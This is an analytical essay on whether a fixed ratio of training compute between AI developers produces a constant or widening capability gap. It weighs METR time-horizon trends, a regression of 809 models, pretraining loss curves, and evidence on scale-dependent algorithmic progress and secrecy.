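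Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees newer evidence against a strict compute bottleneck. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Davidson concludes that additional AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace without hitting a compute limit. He still considers it plausible that such limits will appear later.

### Forecast delays

Whitfill and colleagues forecast time horizons by combining the proportional relationship with OpenAI's projections of its own spending. Under those projections, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. The forecast date for a one-month horizon at 50% reliability is 2033, compared with 2029 under the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the one-month horizon arrives seven years later than under the simple trend.

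Milestones with longer horizons or higher reliability are delayed more because models reach them later, so more of the progress happens after compute growth has slowed. If γ falls as compute grows, the delays are longer still, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability comes seven years late instead of two.

If γ stayed constant, a slowdown that affected A and B equally would not change the ratio of their horizons, but it would lengthen the lag because B would take longer to cover the same ratio. With a horizon ratio of 2.8, halving the growth rate would lengthen the lag from 11 months to 21.

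### Faster growth without faster compute growth

Horizons soon began to grow faster than the steady trend in the model. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The November 2026 figure is about 110 days, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year. If horizon growth were proportional to compute growth, that rate would have had to rise to about tenfold to explain a horizon doubling time of 135 days instead of 210. Their series for OpenAI's total compute shows no such change and is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale from 2018 to 2025.

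Reinforcement learning is the most likely explanation, because METR's tasks have checkable answers and Epoch AI found the recent acceleration on tasks of that kind. A new training method is hard to fit into a model where algorithms improve smoothly with experimental compute. A 2025 reply to *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* predicted that trends would probably change once reinforcement learning used as much compute as pretraining, and that the new slope would be visible only in 2026 and 2027.

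The acceleration's effect on the gap depends on which part of the equation changed. If reinforcement learning raised the multiplier M for every developer, a tenfold compute ratio still gives a horizon ratio of 2.8. If it raised γ instead, so that each increase in effective compute now lengthens horizons more, the ratio has grown. If a rise in γ accounts for the entire change in doubling time from 210 to 110 days, γ would now be about 0.87, and a tenfold compute ratio would give a horizon ratio of 7.4. The record of frontier horizons over time cannot distinguish the two cases, because both would produce the same faster trend. Distinguishing them requires horizons for large and small models trained with the same reinforcement learning recipe, but the model families in Whitfill and colleagues' test predate that kind of training.

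### Ratios and hours

Even with perfect measurements, a constant ratio of horizons can look like a constant, widening or shrinking gap, depending on how the gap is expressed. The table shows two developers whose horizons keep a ratio of 4 while both grow 24-fold. The success rates assume a steepness of 0.6.

| | Earlier generation | Later generation |
|---|---|---|
| A's horizon | 1 hour | 24 hours |
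| B's horizon | 15 minutes | 6 hours |
| Ratio | 4 | 4 |
| Difference | 45 minutes | 18 hours |
| Success on 15-minute tasks, A and B | 77% and 50% | 98% and 94% |
| Success on 6-hour tasks, A and B | 17% and 6% | 77% and 50% |

The horizons are in hours of work, so a 24-hour task is about three working days. B would have almost caught up with A on quick fixes, but A's advantage on tasks that take most of a day would have grown from 11 percentage points to 27.

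B always needs two doublings to reach A's current horizon. That takes 14 months if horizons double every seven months, and about seven months if they double every 3.6 months. The difference in hours can therefore grow 24-fold and the lag can halve while the ratio between the horizons stays constant.

The ratio of two models' horizons is arguably the most natural measure of the gap between them, because METR's curve is linear in the logarithm of task length and horizons have grown roughly exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian challenge the first reason. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI models hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of task length. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier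 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

In the table, half of the earlier gap on a logarithmic scale, from 15 to 30 minutes, falls within this flat stretch, and none of the later gap does. By Nguyen and Fithian's measure, A's advantage in ability would roughly double between the two generations while the ratio of horizons stayed at 4. The flat stretch could also exaggerate gaps between models with horizons of a few minutes, as GPT-4 had, because a small improvement in ability can raise a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30. If later models with the same compute ratio showed a smaller ratio of horizons, part of the decline could be due to their having passed the flat stretch.

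## How much of a gap comes from something other than compute

If developer A always has r times developer B's compute, the gap between their models is the slope times log10(r), plus the difference between their offsets. The estimates so far have tried to remove the offsets to isolate the slope, but the size of the offsets matters too. If developers' offsets are similar, the developer with more compute will nearly always lead. Large differences in offsets could cancel the effect of a tenfold compute ratio, or double it.

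Two publications from 2026 seem to disagree about how much factors other than compute contribute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) attributes 80–90% of the best models' performance to training compute. Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years.

### A regression on 809 models

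Mertens and colleagues, who work at MIT, collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They adjusted the scores so that random guessing earns zero, and converted each score y into log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), which have no ceiling. They then fitted this equation, with C for training compute:

log-odds = constant + β · log10(C) + period effect + developer effect + residual

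The slope is β, and the offset consists of a period effect, a developer effect and a residual. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, and takes one value for each of three periods of 9 to 12 months. The developer effect, the "secret sauce" of the paper's title, captures whatever makes one company's models better than another's for the same compute. The residual is whatever remains for an individual model.

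Most of the models are open-weight, with training compute calculated from parameters and training tokens. For 16 others, including important closed models, Mertens and colleagues used estimates of size and training data from the website LifeArchitect.ai. They left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use when answering.

Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds (standard error 0.19), which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. The other effects convert into compute multiples:

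multiple = 10^(effect / β)

With compute and developer held fixed, models in the last period score 0.69 higher than those in the first, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so this is equivalent to a roughly 3.5-fold increase in compute each year.

The developer effects, measured against a group of small developers, range from 2.3-fold for DeepSeek to about 61-fold for Microsoft and Nvidia, with Meta at about 5-fold and OpenAI at about 10-fold. OpenAI's figure is very uncertain because its effect of 0.81 has a standard error of 0.69. The 61-fold figure probably overstates the advantage in algorithms, since some of these companies' small models, such as Microsoft's phi-4, were trained using larger ones. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by pruning a model with 15 billion parameters and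 retraining it on 94 billion tokens. The paper's compute figure for it, 10^21.4 FLOP, is about what the retraining alone required.

Models from the same developer also differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. After the adjustment for compute and period, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. That difference equals about 1.3 in log-odds, more than the effect of a tenfold compute ratio. If these residuals are normally distributed, and developers A and B have equal developer effects, a model from A with ten times the compute of a model from B will still score lower about 13% of the time, and one with twice the compute about 37% of the time. A single pair of models is therefore weak evidence of how much a compute ratio affects scores.

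### Where the 80–90% comes from

To explain progress at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compare the highest-scoring model in the first period of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the highest-scoring model in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The models scored 30.2% and 84.6%, and their training compute figures are 10^23.9 and 10^27.6 FLOP, a ratio of about 5,000. As a check, the researchers repeat the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates. The end point is then DeepSeek V3, which scored 73.2%.

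| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer effects | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Residuals of the two models | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| Change implied by the two scores | +2.5 | +1.8 |

In the main comparison, the improvement expected from compute is larger than the measured improvement, so the residuals are negative. This is because GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute, relative to OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's.

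The 80–90% figure comes from a different calculation, which divides up each model's level of performance rather than the change between the two models. It gives compute a share of 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. These shares depend on the amount of compute used as the starting point. Both are consistent with a starting point near 10^18 FLOP, a million times less compute than Llama 2 70B used. Starting from 10^21 FLOP would lower them to just over 60% and just under 85%. Neither pair of numbers measures how much of the gap between two rival models compute explains.

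The choice of Llama 2 70B as the starting point also makes compute look more important. OpenAI released GPT-4 four months before Llama 2 came out, and GPT-4 scores about 125 on the ECI, while no Llama 2 model scores above 114. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The paper's figure for GPT-4.5 is about 200 times that, compared with 5,000 times the compute of Llama 2 70B.

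Even that may be too much, because OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4.5 or of its training data. If the paper's figure is ten times too high, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.1 at the same slope, and the negative residual shrinks from −1.3 to −0.5.

The check with DeepSeek V3 has a more serious problem. DeepSeek reported 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The paper's figure of 10^25.8 FLOP is what the standard formula gives with all 671 billion parameters. With only the active ones, the formula gives 10^24.5, about 4 times the compute of Llama 2 70B, and compute contributes about 0.5 of the 1.8 rather than 1.5. The mistake may also be one reason why DeepSeek looks the least efficient of the major developers. (The contributions in this column add up to only 1.2, and the paper gives the total as 2.5,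 so there is probably another error.) The corrected figure suggests that factors other than compute mattered more, whereas Mertens and colleagues take the check as confirmation that compute is the main driver of frontier performance.

### Whether the slope changed

The main regression assumes that a fixed compute ratio gives a constant gap, so it can't test whether this is true. It uses the same slope for every period and holds each developer's advantage constant over time. In an appendix, Mertens and colleagues let the slope vary by period. The estimates are 0.64 in the first period, 0.77 in the second and 0.80 in the third, which would mean a widening gap. But the increase of 0.16 between the first and third periods has a standard error of 0.19, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of a third in the slope to a rise of more than 80%. They had too few models from each developer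 to test whether the developers' advantages changed.

Comparing models by size gives the opposite impression. Mertens and colleagues split 122 models from major developers at the median training compute and fitted each half separately. The slope is 1.10 (standard error 0.24) for the smaller models and 0.47 (0.12) for the larger ones. Taken at face value, a tenfold compute advantage corresponds to a capability gap less than half as large between two large models as between two small ones, and the gap would shrink as both developers scaled up.

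Inaccurate compute figures could explain much of this difference. The larger half contains the closed models with third-party compute estimates and mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek V3. Errors in compute flatten a fitted line. The result is suggestive at best, but it's a reason to be cautious about applying the average slope of 0.79 to frontier models.

Algorithms also play a bigger role among the larger models. Their period effect is 0.80, which at a slope of 0.47 is equivalent to about 50 times as much compute, or roughly 11-fold a year. This figure is very uncertain too, because it is based on only 61 models.

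### What the loss curves add

Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses on 22 November 2026, and Kaplan published Anthropic's on 4 December. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). OpenAI calls this log-perplexity. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, or 47%.

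These figures can't measure a gap between OpenAI and Anthropic because loss depends on the test text, which for OpenAI comes from its own codebase, and on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change, so even comparisons within one company need care. Both companies plot loss against date. Raschka would have liked OpenAI to plot it against training compute, which would help show how much of the improvement came from larger training runs.

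The curves are more useful for showing how much a model's capability can change while its loss stays the same. 机器之心 reports the losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss (company's own scale) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
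| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Scores rose 10.5 points over eight months across the three Sonnet models, with no change in loss. At the average Llama slope of about 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, the same gain would take about 14 times as much compute. Anthropic's choice of benchmarks doesn't seem to explain this, since Ho and colleagues also find a gain of about 10 points on their scale. They scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning, so part of the gain comes from compute spent on answering. Claude 3.6 Sonnet, Anthropic's October 2024 update of 3.5, was not a reasoning model, so its 3-point gain must have come from elsewhere, presumably other changes in post-training.

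OpenAI's models show a larger effect. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's 22-point gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. This kind of gain can't show up in loss, and a model's chain of thought does not lower loss either.

The relationship between loss and capability isn't stable among Anthropic's newer models either. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the index rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, loss fell by 0.011, over five times as much, but the index rose by only 4.8 points.

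### The acceleration in OpenAI's loss

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR put the acceleration at 4- to 10-fold and found no comparable acceleration in the ECI.

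If the ECI had kept its old relationship to loss, its growth would also have sped up about sevenfold, from 14 points a year to about 100. In a note on 5 December, METR suggested why it didn't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026, in Swedish) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so two models can predict text equally well while one gains much more from reasoning at length. METR describes the note as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual research.

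gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that the acceleration has a more ordinary cause. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then around March 2026 combined two years of accumulated research with compute it had not yet used. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the new base model, Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw doesn't claim this explanation is definitely right, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat.

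The long plateau in OpenAI's curve fits gw's account. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. But OpenAI acknowledges that it has little held-out data. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

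If gw is right, much of the jump came from extra compute and delayed research, and the faster rate may not last. It would also mean that a developer's models can lag for two years behind what its compute makes possible, then catch up in a few months. During those months, the capability gap between the developer and a rival would change far more than the ratio of their compute.

### How far the two claims conflict

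Kaplan and Mertens et al. mostly describe different models. The regression in Mertens et al. ends in March 2025 and excludes reasoning models, while Kaplan looks back from the end of 2026, when nearly all the leading models were reasoning models. Two comparisons from OpenAI show how much this difference matters. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model, loss fell and the index rose by 10 points, as expected if a larger training run drove the improvement. The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to the reasoning model o3, though loss barely changed. Mertens et al. say that including their ten reasoning models makes frontier progress less dependent on compute, though compute remains the largest factor.

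The effect of a model's release date is hard to separate from the effect of reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the best ECI score began rising faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. Only the last year of the MIT data falls after that date, and the data lack the models that contributed most to the acceleration.

The choice of benchmark seems to matter less. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold and the spread within developers rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. By their method, compute still accounted for nearly three-quarters of the best models' performance. However, both tests consist of short questions, and neither covers the long programming tasks on which reinforcement learning has probably helped most.

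Errors in the compute data could matter as much as the missing reasoning models. Correcting the figure for DeepSeek V3 alone reverses the result of the paper's main robustness check, and the figure for GPT-4.5 may also be too high.

Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress lies between the two claims. They use the slope from the Llama families to calculate an offset for every model. Among the best models, excluding distilled ones, the offset rises by 0.297 units a year. The average slope is 0.168 units per unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, so the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

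The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with algorithms accounting for a little over half of the improvement and compute for the rest. This split is uncertain because Ho and colleagues' range for the rise in the offset is about 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or a fifth to nine-tenths of the total. The Llama 3.1 slope is flatter than the average, so using it instead attributes more of the improvement to algorithms and raises the estimated annual efficiency gain from about sixfold to 20-fold.

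Recent evidence favours Kaplan's side of that range. Anthropic has disclosed that it trained some of its 2026 frontier models with less than 10^26 FLOP, under five times the estimate for GPT-4. At the average Llama slope, five times the compute adds about 6 ECI points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, almost 30 points above GPT-4, so a model that advanced the frontier in 2026 presumably scored higher. Compute would explain at most about a fifth of the improvement. The estimate of GPT-4's compute is weak, but even if the true figure was a tenth of it, compute would explain only about half.

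Kaplan therefore seems to be right about recent growth in capabilities. Mertens and colleagues have a good case for non-reasoning models up to early 2025, though a weaker one than their headline figure suggests. But the causes of growth over time can differ from the causes of a gap between two developers at one date. Even if algorithms accounted for nearly all progress since 2023, compute could still account for the whole gap between A and B if both had the same algorithms.

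### When an offset cancels a tenfold compute ratio

Suppose developer A trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and developer B trains one with 10^25 in the same month. If they use the same recipe, Ho and colleagues' average slope gives A a lead of 0.39 units, or about 9 ECI points. If A's recipe is instead a year older than B's, B's offset is 0.30 units higher than A's, and A's lead falls to 0.09 units, or about 2 points. If A's recipe is 16 months older, the offset difference is 0.39 units and the models tie, despite the tenfold difference in compute.

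The 16-month estimate is uncertain because the slope is uncertain. A loses its lead after about 8 months with the Llama 3.1 figures and after about 21 months with the Llama 2 figures.

The offsets of two real models can differ by more than this. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and o3 scores 2.51. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much training compute as o3, an illustrative ratio that OpenAI has not confirmed, it should lead by 0.39 units. It trails by 0.42, so on that assumption their offsets differ by 0.81 units, equivalent to more than a hundredfold increase in training compute. Part of that difference reflects the extra compute o3 uses to answer each question.

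Such a difference need not last, because a rival can adopt the same training methods. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a 2024 thread with posts as late as late 2026), nostalgebraist argues that something like this happened between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's best ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, and it then caught up with OpenAI. nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If one developer gains 14 points a year and another gains 7, a 7-point gap opens within a year. A sixfold compute ratio would produce the same gap at the average Llama slope.

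Much of what raises offsets is available to everyone. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. At that budget, better data had the same effect as 12 times as much compute, and better model recipes the same effect as 3.7 times as much. Multiplying the two gives about 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than twofold a year, well below Ho and colleagues' sixfold. Patel and Han tested only pretraining, on fairly easy benchmarks and at a tiny fraction of frontier scale, so their total may be too low for leading models. Any developer could have used these datasets and recipes, so the gains would raise both A's and B's offsets. A lasting difference between the two has to come from data and methods that one developer has and the other can't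 obtain, or from methods that work better for the developer with more compute.

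## The argument that a fixed compute ratio gives a widening gap

The case for a widening gap relies on private methods as well as methods that favour the developer with more compute. It has three premises:

- Some algorithmic improvements save a larger share of the compute in larger training runs.
- A developer with more compute can run more and larger experiments, so it finds improvements sooner.
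- That developer can keep some of its improvements private.

Savings that grow with scale raise the slope, which could widen the gap even if both developers use the same methods. The gap could also widen at a constant slope, because earlier discovery and secrecy raise A's offset relative to B's. An objection to one mechanism therefore does not refute the whole argument.

### Savings that grow with scale

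Most of the evidence comes from experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language models 22,000 times as efficient in using training compute between 2012 and 2023. They replaced the features of a small modern Transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most features made little difference. When they reverted four at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, rather than the 3.43 times expected from multiplying the separate results.

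Next they compared Transformers with LSTMs, the earlier design that Transformers replaced. They trained both on the same web text at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and about 20 million for the LSTMs. No model can predict text perfectly, so some loss always remains, and they set this floor at 1.9. The rest of the loss fell as a power of training compute, C:

loss − 1.9 = constant × C^(−α)

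The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute therefore removes 19% of a Transformer's avoidable loss but only 14% of an LSTM's. An LSTM would need about 24 times the compute to remove 19%. In runs of around 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach the same loss, and this ratio reached 29 within the experiments. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2017, it is about 77. The Transformer with four older features had an exponent of 0.089, so those features barely affected scaling.

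The other large scale-dependent change concerned how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data. In 2020, a paper led by Kaplan recommended using most additional compute to make the model bigger. Under that rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model with 5.4 times the parameters on 1.9 times the tokens. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed with their Chinchilla model that a more even split works better, with roughly 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens. The benefit of this correction is small in small runs and grows with scale. Under a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, it reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 in a run of 10^20 FLOP, 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24.

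For the largest runs of 2023, they estimate a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7 and everything else 2.6. The first two gains depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold. They conclude that developers with large compute budgets have gained much more from new algorithms than those with small budgets.

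### When a steeper slope widens the gap

Suppose, for example, that developers A and B both adopt a new method that multiplies effective compute by a factor proportional to F^0.1, where F is training compute. Effective compute is then proportional to F^1.1. If A has ten times B's training compute, its effective compute is now 10^1.1, or about 12.6, times B's. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points, A's lead grows from 10 points to 11.

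The lead then stops growing. Both developers still use the method in the next generation, so the ratio of effective compute stays at 12.6 and the lead stays at 11 points. The lead keeps growing only if each generation brings a new improvement of this kind.

| Generation | A single improvement, adopted in generation 2 | A new improvement in every generation from 2 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10-fold, 10 points | 10-fold, 10 points |
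| 2 | 12.6-fold, 11 points | 12.6-fold, 11 points |
| 3 | 12.6-fold, 11 points | 15.8-fold, 12 points |
| 4 | 12.6-fold, 11 points | 20-fold, 13 points |

The Transformer was a much stronger case than the one in the table. It turned a tenfold compute ratio into a 24-fold one, measured in the compute an LSTM would have needed, but it did so only once.

The gap in points can widen without the lag in months growing. If both developers multiply their training compute by 4.5 each year, B will reach A's current compute in about 18 months. If they also share methods, B's algorithms will then be at least as good as A's are now, so B's lag cannot exceed about 18 months, however steep the slope becomes.

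Scale-dependence does affect how close the lag comes to that limit. Suppose algorithms seem to improve sixfold a year. If the new methods work equally well at every scale, B benefits immediately, and its effective compute grows 27-fold a year (6 × 4.5). It then matches A's current model in about 8 months. If the apparent progress comes only from an old method that helps more in larger runs, B has to wait for its own compute to grow, which takes the full 18 months. Scale-dependent methods would therefore weaken the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe, in which a given level of performance gets cheaper each year, because developers with small budgets would gain little from them.

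### Whether more compute finds improvements sooner

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. In this model, if two developers have equal labour but one has ten times the research compute, that developer progresses 2.8 times as fast.

Large experiments can also reveal things that small ones miss. A researcher whose largest run used 10^20 FLOP could easily have mistaken the 1.2-fold Chinchilla saving for noise. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that this is one reason the error survived until 2022, and that another is that finding it took many expensive large runs. Many ideas also look good in small runs but fail in large ones, according to Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 and whom Anson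 Ho cites in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. A developer that cannot afford the large test will waste some of its real training runs on such ideas.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute past discoveries took. It covers 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each one, it estimates the total operations used in the original paper's experiments and the combined speed of the chips. By these estimates, a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and so would a limit of eight H100 chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training compute because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic, though testing some of them took many chips.

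The Transformer would easily have stayed within both caps. "Attention Is All You Need" used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, on a machine with roughly 1% of the speed of eight H100s. The discovery that accounts for most of the scale-dependent progress therefore came from small experiments, and showing that it was better did not require frontier-scale runs.

This is mainly evidence against the idea that a compute advantage brings earlier discoveries. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because they already have enough chips for it. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute in 2026 has far more than eight H100s. Barnett also finds that the compute behind a typical innovation, leaving out those that needed almost none, has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the training compute of frontier models has grown four- to fivefold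 a year. If the two developers keep a fixed ratio and B's research compute grows as fast as its training compute, a typical innovation takes a smaller share of B's research compute over time.

The study has several limits as evidence against a widening gap. The caps rule out half the innovations, and the count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. Barnett counts only the compute behind published results. He leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work to confirm that a method holds up at scale, which can take far more compute than the first experiments. He also has no data on innovations inside closed companies or on post-training, where much of the recent progress has come from. Above all, a cap shows whether a discovery was possible, while the argument for a widening gap is about who makes it first, since B could be able to find every improvement and still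 find most of them a year late.

Even a permanent advantage in research speed might not widen the gap for long. In Whitfill and colleagues' model of compute and research, ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, so A's lead in algorithms grows and then levels off.

### How long methods stay private

Leading developers try to keep their methods secret. Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Kaplan remarks that developers rarely share data such as the trend in their pretraining loss. This suggests that Anthropic thinks it has something worth hiding, but it doesn't show that the methods will stay hidden for long.

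Mertens and colleagues infer from the differences between developers that some efficiency progress is proprietary, and that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. But they think these private advantages help developers less in keeping a lead at the frontier than in building smaller, cheaper models with the same capabilities. These methods are at least as useful to a developer that is short of compute as to one with plenty.

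How much secrecy adds to the gap depends on how long each method stays secret. Suppose A's algorithms improve sixfold a year and B learns each new method six months after A starts using it. B's algorithms are always six months behind, which is equivalent to having about 2.4 times less compute. At the average Llama slope of 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, that adds about 3.5 points to A's lead. This addition stays the same in every generation and grows only if B's delay gets longer or progress speeds up.

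Suppose instead that there are no leaks, that A has ten times B's research compute, and that ideas do not get harder to find. By the formula Tadepalli uses, A then progresses 2.8 times as fast as B. If A's algorithms improve sixfold a year, B's improve about 1.9-fold. A's advantage in effective compute more than triples every year, which adds about 4.5 points a year to the gap. The argument that the gap widens indefinitely requires something close to this scenario.

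Innovations seem to have reached other developers after a delay, rather than never leaking at all. Google's researchers published the Transformer and DeepMind's published the Chinchilla result, so the two largest scale-dependent improvements were available to everyone. All 36 innovations in Barnett's study are also public. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 he lists for DeepSeek-V3, which suggests that a developer with less compute can contribute its own innovations, although he warns that companies tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek also released a reasoning model within months of OpenAI's o1.

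However, publication only partly answers the argument. It removes the advantage in offset but leaves the effect on the slope, because a published method that works better in larger runs still helps A more than B. Companies have also become more secretive since 2022, so the next discovery as big as the Transformer or Chinchilla may not be published, as those were.

Scale-dependent algorithmic improvements become harder to keep secret as training runs grow because, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out, they become more obvious. If nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a very poor implementation of it would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale. B may therefore rediscover A's method once its own runs are large enough, even without a leak.

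### One-off gains

Byrnes explains how a single discovery can look like continuous progress. Suppose Transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at the compute scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. If developers switched to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute, a study using LSTMs as its baseline would find a further tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, even though the algorithms had stayed the same.

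Gundlach and colleagues show that measured growth in efficiency depends on the baseline. For a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while the advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two. The comparison with ordinary Transformers is the relevant one for two developers who both switched to Transformers years ago. Their gap widened when they switched, and the 88% figure is no reason to expect it to widen again.

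The argument therefore depends on whether new scale-dependent improvements keep arriving. Mixture-of-experts models may be one such improvement. Gundlach and colleagues assume they give a constant twofold compute saving, but Forethought cites two other studies in which the saving grows with scale. One estimates a 7-fold saving at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold saving at 10^20 FLOP. The higher estimate is for the smaller run, so the size of the effect is highly uncertain.

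Reinforcement learning for reasoning may matter more. A model has to solve some of its training tasks before training can reinforce its successes, and Forethought notes that small models seem to level off much lower than large ones. It expects the gains to depend on scale but finds no conclusive evidence that they do. No published study shows how the saving from this kind of training varies with compute.

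Other improvements may lose value in larger runs. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped at small scale but became counterproductive with enough compute. Patel and Han suspect that better data, the main source of the gains in their small models, matters less for larger ones, which have the capacity to learn from poor text too. An improvement whose effect is proportional to F^−0.1 would turn a tenfold compute ratio into an effective ratio of 7.9. If a generation brings one improvement of each kind, with exponents of 0.1 and −0.1, their dependence on compute cancels and the gap does not change.

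### Evidence from small models

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100 chips. Epoch AI points out that the team's largest runs used about 10^18 FLOP (less than 10^17 for LSTMs), while their estimates extend to around 10^23. The estimates therefore extrapolate over at least five orders of magnitude, and the largest training runs of 2026 are three or four orders of magnitude larger still. The relationship between savings and scale could change over that range.

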